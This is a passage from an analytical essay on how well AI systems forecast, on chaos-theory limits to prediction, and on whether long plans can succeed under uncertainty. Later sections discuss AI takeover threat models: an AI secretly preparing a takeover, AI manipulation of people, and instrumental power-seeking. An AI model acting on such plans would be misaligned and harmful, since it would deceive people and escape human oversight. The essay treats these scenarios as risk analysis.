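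Half the questions in each round are "dataset questions", which software generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics. AI systems caught up with superforecasters on these in May 2026, and 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard by July. Forecasters can do well on these questions by looking up data and working out how often similar things have happened before, which suits language models. The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The Forecasting Research Institute considers them the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgement about one-off events. In July, Cassi's system became the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

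The two kinds of question overlap more than their names suggest. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute's own examples of market questions include whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, a question about climate data. Good Judgment's clients more often ask about new geopolitical situations for which there is little data.

A bigger weakness is that the human forecasts are old. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that 39 superforecasters made them all on a single day in July 2024. AI systems have answered different questions since, so the comparison depends on the correction for question difficulty. On market questions, the institute subtracts the squared error of the market's price from the forecaster's Brier score. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on 57 market questions and the market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score was −0.0173. Cassi's system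 had an adjusted score of −0.0220.

The correction is imperfect, since forecasters tend to do better relative to the market on questions where the market is unsure. But Dominus estimates that the mix of questions the superforecasters received changed their score by only 0.0006. Good Judgment's complaint about working conditions is harder to correct for. The superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and did little to update their forecasts, although they forecast better in teams.

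The institute warns that the comparison becomes less reliable over time, and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but does not appear to have published results from it by early December.

### Copying and luck

ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price along with each market question, so an AI system could score well by repeating the price. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus found that ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 68.1 on the index when they saw the price and 51.5 when they didn't, which is hardly better than answering 50 percent to every question. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, and three quarters of the entries on the main leaderboard did no better than that.

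Copying market prices cannot explain the best results, though. In August, Cassi's system scored about 76.6 on market questions, and the superforecasters, who also saw the prices, scored 75.6. Even a system that copied newer prices on the day its forecasts were due would have scored only about 72.3.

Luck is harder to rule out. Dominus compared 527 entries with the market and found that 442 did significantly worse. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median did clearly better, and neither result remained significant after a standard correction for running so many tests. Chance alone would produce about two such results on average. Dominus replies that other people had named these two beforehand, so they were not picked out of hundreds of entries after the fact. That argument is good for the superforecasters, whom the institute had chosen as its human standard before anyone knew how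 they would do, but weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute had named because it ranked high on the same leaderboard.

Developers can also enter more than one system. The startup Torchcast, for instance, had three entries at the top of the preliminary leaderboard in July. If a company submits ten equally good systems, the highest-scoring one will probably look better than it is.

According to Good Judgment's summary, a *Financial Times* test of forecasts about US interest rates also found that the AI system relied heavily on markets. The system did as well as the market, and its written explanations cited market prices as a main source. Good Judgment says its superforecasters beat both in September 2025, when they put the chance of a rate cut at 100 percent while the market stayed in the low 90s, though one correct forecast is weak evidence of greater skill. A system that mostly follows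 the market gives its user little information that rivals could not look up themselves.

### Professionals against bots

Metaculus runs a contest series, now called FutureEval, that avoids some of these problems. Ten professional forecasters and a team of ten AI bots answer the same questions, and Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It picks the bots by their results on questions that the professionals did not answer, so lucky results there give the team no advantage in the comparison. It then combines each team's forecasts, taking the median on yes-or-no questions, and compares the two.

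The scores below come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* and, for the latest round, from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Round | Bot team's score | Significant lead for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
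| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that about 16 points separated GPT-4o from the much newer GPT-5.1 on a related Metaculus measure. The bot team closed a larger gap in about a year.

A lead is statistically significant if equally good teams would rarely show one that large by chance. In summer 2026 the p-value was 0.935, so equally good teams would show a gap of at least 0.26 points in more than nine rounds out of ten. But Metaculus warns against treating a result like this as a tie. The 95 percent confidence interval for spring 2026, the range of true scores reasonably consistent with the data, ran from −4.87 to 2.37. The professionals might really have been almost five points better, or the bots more than two points better.

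The professionals' lead was not significant in either the fourth quarter of 2024 or spring 2026. But the 2024 interval ran from −18.8 to 1, so they could easily have been far ahead then, while the spring 2026 interval excludes any lead that large. The spring 2026 interval also lies entirely above the one for the second quarter of 2025, which ended at −11.41, so the improvement since then is very unlikely to be luck.

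Individual professionals still have an edge over individual bots. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. The bots gain more from combining their forecasts. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2 or better. But adding weaker bots lowers a team's score, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

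Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament with about fifty questions each season. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and a bot from Preseen came third, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July article by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten. At that time, forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot a 15 percent chance of winning the summer Cup. On 20 August, with the Cup still under way, a bot led and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville compares these placings to exhibition results. With so many people and bots competing over so few questions, whoever finishes first has probably been lucky as well as skilful.

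### Will AI stop at the human level?

Alexander disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about most things, but he had found no decisive refutation of their prediction about AI forecasting and proposed using it as a test. He argued that if AI reaches the level of the best humans and levels off there, that level may be special in some way, and Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research, at least for the near future. If AI goes far beyond that level, he thought people should worry that the same will happen with other skills. He expected to have a good idea of the answer by mid-2027 and a decisive answer by mid-2028.

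Parity does not show whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right, because they predicted only that AI would not do much better than trained humans. The speed at which AI approached the human level does not settle the question either. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute extended its trend line and projected parity in November 2026, but it reported likely parity about four months before that date. The trend predicted progress well up to the human level, but progress would have to slow there if humans are near the limit of what anyone can forecast.

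The two Metaculus rounds of 2026 are too imprecise to show whether progress has begun to slow. General-purpose models had been gaining about 0.9 points a month, so the bot team might have been expected to gain three or four points between spring and summer, but it gained one. The margin of error in spring alone was 3.6 points in either direction. If future questions vary as much as the spring questions did, narrowing the margin to two points would take more than 300 questions answered by both teams, about three times as many as in spring.

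The same results contain one sign that humans are not quite at the limit. The professionals had the better forecast on 64 percent of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the two teams must have disagreed often. When two equally accurate teams disagree, the average of their forecasts has a better expected Brier score than either team, which would be impossible if either were already at the limit. The possible gain depends on how far apart the forecasts were. A small gain would be consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about *meaningful* outperformance.

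Current AI systems also have faults that developers could probably fix. De Neufville mentions bots' inability to read some web pages, mistakes in applying probability, and overconfidence. Fixing these would improve forecasts without any new insight into politics. I expect AI to move somewhat past the best unaided humans, but I see nothing in these results to suggest a lead like the one it has over them in chess.

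A fair test would have to specify what help the humans can use. Someone who copies an AI system's forecasts will do exactly as well as the system, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction can fail only if the humans' tools are much simpler than the AI they compete with. Narayanan and Kapoor specify "simple automated tools", but AI assistants are already changing how well people forecast. *AI forecasting in 2026* mentions an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, now a very old model, improved accuracy by 24 to 28 percent.

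Even if AI forecasts stopped getting more accurate, their low price would let people use them in new ways. Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of common colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It consulted 212 sources and answered in five minutes, for $8. A team of human superforecasters might take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars. An adviser choosing among hundreds of possible moves could afford an AI forecast for each, but not a human team's. The startups that report large profits on prediction markets may owe them partly to this speed and thoroughness, without forecasting any single event better than the best humans.

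### Beyond short questions with clear answers

Nearly all this evidence concerns events that are in the near future and easy to check. The spring FutureEval round opened in January 2026, and every question had an answer by May. Typical questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. Good forecasts of this kind could help a trader or a campaign manager, but anyone planning to gain lasting power would also have to foresee developments that are years away or have few precedents.

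There is much less evidence about long-range forecasts. When asked whether colds would halve by 2040, FutureSearch gave a 7 percent chance, Preseen's system gave 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster said 5 to 10 percent. The agreement is reassuring, but nobody can check the answer until 2040, and forecasters who use similar methods may share the same mistake. They do seem to share one about AI progress, which Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it then solved one.

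AI systems are also weak at conditional forecasts, which planning and persuasion require. The Forecasting Research Institute tested them around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand what the conditional questions meant. Experts who spoke to Alexander in November 2026 thought the systems were still worse at this than top superforecasters, and would not guess whether they were better than an average smart person. The experts expected a better measurement within a few months.

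Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead in the same way as the lobbyist's phone calls. For example, an opposition victory may predict a bad economy only because a bad economy helped the opposition win. An AI system could try to isolate the effect of the victory by forecasting many combinations of circumstances and comparing those that differ only in who wins. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team to forecast but manageable for software. At least one company does something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works.

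History happens only once, so nobody can observe what would have followed from a different choice. The institute's researchers are working around this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build rival civilizations. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times to see how much difference the decision made. They can then score AI systems' forecasts of that difference, although a game with fixed rules is far easier to predict than a real government.

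## How quickly does prediction fail as the horizon lengthens?

Because there is so little evidence about long-range forecasts, people who argue about the limits of superintelligence have borrowed from chaos theory, which gives exact answers for some physical systems. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. A forecaster never knows the starting state perfectly, so even if the system follows strict laws, the small initial error eventually grows large enough to make the forecast useless.

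### The price of a longer horizon

Suppose a forecaster's measurement of the starting state is off by a small amount δ. The error grows in proportion to its own size, as a debt does under compound interest, so after a time t it is about

δ × exp(λt)

The number λ is called the Lyapunov exponent, and a larger λ means faster growth. If Δ is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, the forecast stays useful until δ × exp(λt) reaches Δ. Solving for t gives the length of time for which prediction works:

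T ≈ (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

Because of the logarithm, large improvements in measurement extend the forecast only a little. If errors double every day, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely adds about ten days, since ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. The next thousandfold improvement adds only another ten. A more intelligent forecaster might reduce the initial error by designing better instruments and finding better equations, but this would not change λ, which is a property of the system. Weather forecasts have improved at a steady pace, and Heninger and Johnson guess that this took exponentially growing computing power because the problem gets exponentially harder.

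Heninger works through a simple case in a post about pinball for AI Impacts. A ball bounces between three round disks on a flat, frictionless board. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gaps between the disks, L, are 5 cm wide. Suppose the ball's path is off by a small distance d. The ball then hits the disk at a slightly different point, where the angle of the curved surface differs by at least d/R. The bounce doubles that difference, so the ball leaves in a direction that is off by at least 2d/R. By the time it has crossed the gap to the next disk, its path is off by at least

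L × 2d/R = 5d

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. An initial error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to at least 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 cm, after twelve bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody could predict whether the ball will hit the next disk. A measurement a thousand times more precise would extend the prediction by at most ln(1000)/ln(5), or about 4.3, bounces.

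Heninger argues that twelve bounces is the limit for any intelligence, because quantum mechanics prevents anyone from positioning the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. I think this is too strict, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle constrains heavy objects much less than light ones. By my estimate, it would allow a precision of about 10⁻¹⁷ metres for a steel pinball. That is ten million times finer than the width of an atom, but it would add only ten bounces, so Heninger is right that the limit is low, even if it is higher than twelve.

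### The weather

Meteorologists have long thought that a particular day's weather can be forecast at most about two weeks ahead. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this limit to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days.

Under the formula alone, a forecast could reach any horizon if the initial error were small enough. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere has an absolute limit, because errors in small features such as clouds grow much faster than errors in large ones such as storm systems. Suppose an error takes five days to spread from features 500 km wide to features 1,000 km wide, half as long to spread from 250 km to 500 km, and so on down. The total time is 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … days, which never exceeds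 ten, however small the initial error. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "real" butterfly effect and notes that some chaotic systems lack it.

Weather forecasts are not yet useful two weeks ahead. Forecasters commonly call a forecast useful if the correlation between the predicted and actual departures from what is normal for the date is at least 0.6. By that standard, the AI weather model Pangu-Weather is useful up to 9.3 days ahead. One study that Vonich and Hakim cite found that cutting the errors in a forecast's starting conditions to a tenth of today's would extend skill outside the tropics to about 15 days, and in other simulations the limit there was about 17 days. If these simulations are right, even a superintelligence could extend useful forecasts by only about a week.

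Vonich and Hakim think the atmosphere may be predictable for much longer than two weeks. They used GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, to make forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020 and compared them with the weather that followed. They then repeatedly adjusted each starting state to make the forecast fit better. The adjustments were no larger than typical errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state, yet they cut the error at ten days by an average of 86 percent. In a smaller set of 61 cases, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days. Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method requires knowing the weather it predicts. But if small errors ruined every forecast within two weeks, no starting state should produce a forecast that stays useful for almost four weeks.

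The weakness of this argument is that adjusting the millions of numbers in each starting state may have compensated for faults in GraphCast instead of correcting the measurements. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21 percent on average. In a 2026 follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, they left the starting states alone and adjusted GraphCast itself. This reduced the error over ten days by 76 percent, almost as much as the 79 percent from adjusting the starting states, so a large reduction in error does not prove that the measurements were at fault. They now write that possible overfitting "raises uncertainty about our earlier interpretation" of the 30-day result.

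Another reason for doubt is that AI weather models do not reproduce the real butterfly effect. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that in four recent models errors spread to larger scales, as they should, but the rapid early growth of very small errors is missing. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the problem to training data that leave out small, fast processes. In a simplified mathematical model of the atmosphere, an AI trained only on the large-scale variables had a Lyapunov exponent (the rate at which small errors grow) about eight times smaller than the true one. Small errors can therefore leave a long forecast intact in an AI model even if they would have ruined it in the real atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim suggest instead that small-scale errors may hardly affect large weather patterns, in which case the models lose little by ignoring them. The limit might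 be longer than two weeks, but I would not treat 30 days as established.

The missing small-scale detail also seems to help the models. Pangu-Weather has one version that steps forward 24 hours at a time and another that steps forward one hour. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran the one-hour version continuously and found that tiny errors grew much as they do in physics-based simulations, but its forecasts were useful for only two days. The 24-hour version apparently does better because it has learned the average effect of small processes on large ones without tracking them. A political forecaster might similarly do better by learning how governments usually behave than by simulating every minister.

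AI has also undermined some earlier claims about what was impossible. One estimate was that forecasting the weather from past records alone would take about 10³⁰ years of data, but current models do it with about 40. That estimate concerned the difficulty of forecasting well this way. The older limit on how far ahead anyone can forecast a particular day's weather has held up much better, since even these models lose useful skill after nine or ten days.

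### From the weather to the brain

Heninger and Johnson extend the argument from weather to people. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) collects evidence of chaos at scales from molecules to societies. Experimenters have found chaotic firing in single neurons and small networks. In a rabbit's olfactory bulb, which processes smells, neurons normally fire chaotically but settle into a regular pattern when the rabbit detects a smell it has learned.

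Where brain activity is chaotic, small errors in a forecast grow very quickly. In one network of guinea pig neurons, errors doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. During an epileptic seizure, when chaos is unusually easy to detect, they double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. At the seizure's rate, measuring the brain a million times more precisely would extend a forecast of its activity by only six to ten seconds. An AI that tested remarks on an emulation of someone's brain therefore could not rely on the emulation to match the real brain's activity for long, at least where that activity is chaotic.

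The step from neurons to behaviour is much less certain. Researchers disagree about whether recordings of normal activity across the whole brain show chaos or only noise. Nobody knows whether the brain amplifies atomic-scale randomness up to what a person says and does, or whether the randomness averages out at some level in between. Heninger and Johnson think it "likely" that chaos makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, but only "plausible" that some human abilities depend on amplified atomic randomness.

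They also suspect that chaos is useful to brains, because otherwise evolution would have removed more of it. RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024) describes a computational analysis in which chaos could help the brain estimate probabilities. This gives the idea some support but does not show that people's choices are unpredictable.

Heninger accepts that much of human behaviour is predictable. Some of it depends on parts of the brain that are not behaving chaotically at the time. Even where the details are chaotic, the statistics may be stable. For example, nobody can forecast the weather in Chicago on a particular day next July, but anyone can say that July will be warmer than January. In some chaotic systems, however, the statistics also change unpredictably. People can also predict each other by imagining themselves in the other person's place,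 which works because human brains are built alike.

The survey evidence suggests that a lot of behaviour is stable over much longer periods than the neural activity behind it can be predicted. A detailed forecast of chaotic neurons would fail within seconds, but Park and colleagues' participants repeated 79.5 percent of their answers after two weeks.

AI Impacts applies the argument to the idea that a superintelligence could "hack" a person by finding exactly the words or images that would make that person do what it wanted. If emulation is impossible, the best available models of people may be rules of thumb, just as historical averages are the best guide to the weather beyond about ten days. Heninger thinks an AI might manipulate people better than humans can, but finds it plausible that the limit is fairly low. One way to check would be to study the most effective brainwashing humans have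 managed on each other, which Heninger had not yet done.

A reader of the LessWrong copy of Heninger and Johnson's essay objected that humans are already easy to manipulate, and that many people do it well without superintelligence. This seems right to me. Like the car dealer choosing between two remarks, a fraudster needs only a rough picture of the victim. Chaos in the brain may rule out control by emulation, but it doesn't particularly limit persuasion that relies on averages. But it may make precise control harder to maintain. Another reader suggested that if an AI had to keep intervening because the victim's mind kept drifting, a nature retreat might end its influence.

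### Does intelligence matter less for long-range decisions?

Nobody has equations for companies or countries like those for pinball, or has measured their Lyapunov exponents. *Chaos in Humans* cites good evidence of chaos in traffic but only doubtful evidence in financial markets. Traders would exploit any pattern they found in prices until it disappeared, so markets can be unpredictable without being chaotic.

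Barak and Edelman use a looser comparison to argue that skill at processing information brings diminishing returns as the horizon lengthens. They illustrate this with a curve that is a sketch, not a plot of data. At first, a longer horizon makes events more uncertain and harder to predict well, so making the most accurate forecast possible takes more skill, data and computing power. Eventually the system becomes unpredictable, and the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule that anyone can apply. For example, a good model easily beats the average for the date at forecasting tomorrow's weather, but for a particular day three months ahead, the average does about as well as anything.

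If politics and business work the same way, an AI's advantage over humans would be greatest at intermediate horizons. Barak and Edelman expect AI to be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive. Others can test an engineer's bridge design before anyone builds it, but nobody can evaluate a chief executive's ten-year strategy with confidence in advance.

Their main evidence about people comes from a study of Swedish men by Dal Bó and colleagues, which used scores from the army's entrance tests.

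| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| CEOs, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| CEOs, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| CEOs, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |

Doctors and lawyers, who mostly make decisions with shorter horizons, scored higher than politicians and chief executives. Barak and Edelman add that if this kind of intelligence were the key to leadership, leaders should come from the top 0.1 percent, about three standard deviations above the mean. Large companies could presumably afford to hire such people, since their chief executives earned about three times as much as doctors.

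Heninger partly agrees with Barak and Edelman but thinks they have described the effect wrongly. When a system is chaotic, each further gain in intelligence improves the result less, but the skill needed to do as well as possible need not fall, because finding good rules of thumb and learning when to use them can be very difficult. Someone who finds a rule that everybody else has missed could therefore still have an advantage at long horizons. Heninger would also measure the horizon by how chaotic or complex a system is as well as by the time that passes, because an eclipse a century from now is easier to predict than a pinball's position a few seconds from now.

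Heninger also offers a different explanation of the Swedish scores. Chief executives may need charisma as well as intelligence, and few people are exceptional in both. Companies would then often settle for somewhat less intelligence, even if more would still be valuable. An AI system might not face the same trade-off.

The scores have other weaknesses as evidence. Chief executives of large companies scored, on average, almost the same as lawyers and higher than chief executives of small companies, although running a large company presumably requires more long-range planning. No occupation in the table comes close to three standard deviations above the mean, so by Barak and Edelman's test, intelligence would not be the key to medicine either. The averages also reflect how people get these jobs. Medical schools select for academic ability and voters mostly do not, which could produce the same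 gap even if cleverer politicians governed much better. Testing the claim would require comparing more and less intelligent people in the same job to see whether the difference in their results shrinks for decisions with longer horizons.

One reader of the essay disputed the way it classifies jobs, arguing that scientists can have very distant goals too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton set out a programme for proving the Poincaré conjecture long before anyone knew whether it would work, and Grigori Perelman eventually completed the proof.

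Forecasting records are better evidence because they compare people on the same task. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) reports that, in the project that identified the superforecasters, their predictions 300 days ahead were more accurate than other participants' predictions 100 days ahead. Exponential growth of small initial errors does not easily explain this gap. To triple the horizon in the formula, a forecaster has to cube Δ/δ, the ratio of tolerable error to initial error. Someone whose initial error was a hundredth of the tolerable error would have to reduce it to a millionth. The superforecasters' information was not nearly that much better. Probably the other participants were making avoidable mistakes, and skill still mattered a great deal at 300 days.

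At longer horizons the evidence favours Barak and Edelman. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of newspaper readers. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that such forecasting was impossible because large historical developments are too complex. They asked readers to imagine that the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would surely have been very different, and nobody could have foreseen how. The example makes it very plausible that small accidents can change history, but it does not show how soon their effects overwhelm a forecast.

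### Would chaos rule out human planning too?

The main objection to arguments from chaos is that they would also rule out human planning. Yet humans have landed on the moon and fought successful wars by finding and relying on the predictable parts of the world.

Pinball players can control the ball without predicting its whole path, because they can keep correcting its course. Heninger's proof concerns a ball that nobody touches after the launch. He notes that professional players avoid the disks as far as they can. They catch the ball with the flippers, then aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it. The writer Gwern says professionals can play for days without losing a ball, in a tweet that a reader quotes under the LessWrong copy of Heninger's post, *You can't predict a game of pinball*. Heninger is therefore wrong to conclude that someone who cannot predict what will happen cannot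 plan a strategy that works consistently.

Skill can also help in situations that stay unpredictable. Kahneman and Klein give poker and warfare as examples, because the best moves reliably improve the odds without guaranteeing success. A gambler with a 55 percent chance of winning each of 1,000 independent, even-money bets will finish ahead more than 99.9 percent of the time, even though each bet remains hard to predict.

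For the argument from chaos to show that a superintelligence could not plan much better than humans, it would have to be true that humans have already found most of the useful regularities in the world. Nobody has shown this, and it would be hard to show, partly because humans are likely to make more discoveries in the coming decades. The claim would also have to cover every way of avoiding or altering a chaotic system, as well as every way of predicting it.

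The history of weather forecasting gives some reason to doubt that prediction must fail quickly as the horizon lengthens. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* points out that forecasting was mostly guesswork until modern meteorology, so a subject can look unpredictable only because people lack the right theory or instruments. Software could also handle thousands of causes and steps when projecting how a situation will develop, while people can usually handle only about three causes and six steps, according to an estimate by Klein that the paper cites.

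But the objection also does not show that there is much left to find. Heninger compares three games: almost anyone can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, computers have beaten the best humans at chess since 1997, and no intelligence could plan a pinball's path through many bounces. Political forecasting might resemble any of these. Considering more causes does not always help. In the Fragile Families Challenge, a model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries, which could draw on thousands. In forecasting contests, AI has caught up with the best humans but has not clearly passed them.

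The argument from chaos defeats the story of the single remark, because that plan would depend on weather, traffic, accidents and many people's passing thoughts, some of them too chaotic for any forecaster to predict. It is a much weaker objection to a system that makes short-range forecasts, relies on averages and corrects its course.

With Heninger's correction, Barak and Edelman's claim about diminishing returns is plausible for forecasts that nobody can revise. But they do not say at what horizon the returns become negligible in politics or business, and we cannot determine it from the Swedish scores. The superforecasters' results suggest that for many political questions this horizon is longer than 300 days. An AI that could forecast only 300 days ahead could still predict events beyond the next election in many countries, or beyond the next round of a negotiation.

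## Can a long plan succeed when the future cannot be foreseen?

A goal that takes far longer to reach than anyone can forecast can still be achieved if actions can be adjusted along the way. A fixed plan is a list of actions chosen at the start, so it works only if its author foresaw the whole path. With a policy, a rule that chooses each action based on what has happened so far, forecasts need to reach only about as far as the next chance to correct course. For example, one closed road would ruin the trip for a driver who had memorised every turn across an unfamiliar country, but a driver following a navigation app needs to know about the closure only on reaching it.

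*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* accepts that no AI could make one master plan for every contingency, as geniuses in fiction do, but argues that an AI might still beat humans by responding better as events develop. Experts at most games beat novices this way, though they cannot work out a winning strategy from the first move either. Responding well can also help with shocks that nobody foresaw. Tetlock and Dan Gardner, whom the paper quotes, have no evidence that superforecasters could have predicted the attacks of 11 September 2001, but they think superforecasters can answer the kind of question that came next, such as whether the Taliban would hand over Osama bin Laden.

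### How much correction is worth

Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each step has a 95 percent chance of working, and the plan fails if any step does. If the steps are independent, a fixed plan succeeds with probability

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Now suppose the planner notices every failure and can try the failed step once more. A step then fails only if both attempts do, which has a probability of 0.05² = 0.0025. The whole plan succeeds with probability

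(1 − 0.0025)²⁰ ≈ 0.95

Being able to retry can matter more than accuracy. If each attempt had only an 80 percent chance of working, a planner with one retry per step would complete a 20-step plan 44 percent of the time, more often than a fixed plan whose steps each had a 95 percent chance. The difference grows with the length of the plan. With 200 steps, each 95 percent likely to work, a fixed plan would succeed about once in 28,500 attempts, while one retry per step would raise the chance of success to 61 percent, and two retries to 98 percent.

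These figures depend on what happens after a failure. The table changes one assumption at a time for the 20-step plan with one retry.

| After a failed step | Chance that the whole plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| The planner always notices and can retry | 95% |
| One failure in five ends the attempt | 79% |
| The retry works only half the time, because the cause is still there | 60% |
| The planner misses half the failures | 59% |
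| Every failure ends the attempt | 36% |

Secrecy makes the outcome in the last row more likely. A plan with twenty steps, each 95 percent likely to succeed, has one failure on average and a 64 percent chance of at least one. An AI secretly preparing a takeover, as in Bostrom's story, might lose everything the first time a failed step exposed it, and skill at replanning would not help. An AI whose failures look innocent, as an unsuccessful sales pitch does, could keep trying. Uncertainty is therefore a bigger obstacle to plans that must stay hidden than to plans that can proceed openly.

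A plan's chance of success also depends on whether its steps are independent. If a single cause decided all 20 steps, such as whether one minister stayed in office, they would all succeed together 95 percent of the time, so even a fixed plan would usually succeed. But if that cause went against the plan, retrying would achieve nothing.

### Acting with fewer forecasts

A planner can also rely less on forecasts, for example by avoiding unpredictable situations. Skilled pinball players do this when they keep the ball away from the disks. Opponents may not allow this for long. In some pinball machines, a ramp releases extra balls after a player has used it a few times, and AI Impacts guesses that the designers did this to make the game chaotic again.

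Control can also take the place of prediction. A pendulum on a rigid rod normally topples when balanced upside down, but if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough, it stays upright and recovers from small knocks without anyone having to predict them. For a simple pendulum, the pivot's top speed has to exceed the speed an object would reach by falling the pendulum's length, which is about 2 metres per second for a length of 20 cm. Vibration can also steady a double pendulum, in which one rod hangs from another and the motion is normally chaotic. Similarly, a café owner who fears a rise in coffee prices can sign a three-year fixed-price contract instead of forecasting them.

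One reader of Heninger and Johnson's essay argued that chaos helps a would-be controller, because small pushes can steer a system in which small differences grow. Others answered that nobody can control a system further ahead than they can predict it. An opponent who watches the situation more closely can cancel a small push with much less intelligence than it took to design. They can also make decisions at random so that nobody can plan around them.

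Keeping options open is another substitute for foresight. Suppose a factory will earn $100 million if tariffs stay low and lose $60 million if they rise, and the two are equally likely. Building it now would earn $20 million on average. If the company instead pays $5 million for the right to buy the land later, and builds only if tariffs stay low, the average rises to $45 million. A perfect forecast would raise it only to $50 million, so the company gets most of the benefit of foresight without having to predict tariffs.

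A planner can also gather resources, such as cash, that help in most futures. Suppose ten futures are equally likely, and each calls for a different tool that costs $1 today or $3 at short notice. A planner who knows which future is coming spends $1. One who doesn't know can buy all ten tools for $10, or keep $3 in cash and buy the right one when the need becomes clear.

A planner who cannot see far ahead has reason to seek power, because cash, allies, authority and computing power can be put to uses chosen later. With perfect foresight, the planner could collect only what the goal required. Unpredictability makes distant goals harder to reach, but it also strengthens the incentive to seek power, so it is only partly reassuring. The incentive has limits, since resources take effort to gather and guard, and a system whose task ends within hours has little use for a reserve.

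### When feedback is poor

A policy depends on feedback, and some kinds of work provide very little. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites research by James Shanteau which found that weather forecasters, test pilots and accountants develop real expertise, while stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts mostly don't. A weather forecaster repeats the same task and soon learns whether the forecast was right, whereas an intelligence analyst may face a new kind of problem each time and never find out the answer. Political schemers are probably closer to the analyst, since they may not be able to tell whether a minister who stops returning their calls is suspicious or just busy.

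Even clear feedback can arrive too late. The paper retells a case from Klein in which a professor predicted that unemployment in Poland would rise from under 1 percent to perhaps 10 percent after the end of socialism, as the government closed unproductive plants. Unemployment rose more slowly than that, probably because the government was less ruthless than it had promised to be. The professor could account for political caution in the next forecast, but Poland would not go through the same transition again.

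Barak and Edelman argue that slow feedback also makes it hard to train an AI for long-range planning. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, and the training process strengthens those that lead to a reward. Suppose the reward comes only after H steps, and each step has a probability ε of leading to a dead end. An attempt then reaches the reward with probability

(1 − ε)^H

With ε at 5 percent, 36 percent of attempts reach a reward 20 steps away, but only 0.6 percent reach one 100 steps away. A chess program can succeed despite such odds because it can play millions of games and return to any position to try another move, but a company cannot go back to year three of a ten-year strategy and try again.

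Barak and Edelman therefore expect developers to train powerful systems mostly on short-term objectives. They also doubt that an AI could learn the rest on the job. They estimate that a worker takes in about 2 million tokens (word fragments) a year, while a future AI might train on a trillion. A worker would need about 500,000 years to take in that many, although they give the figure as 5 million.

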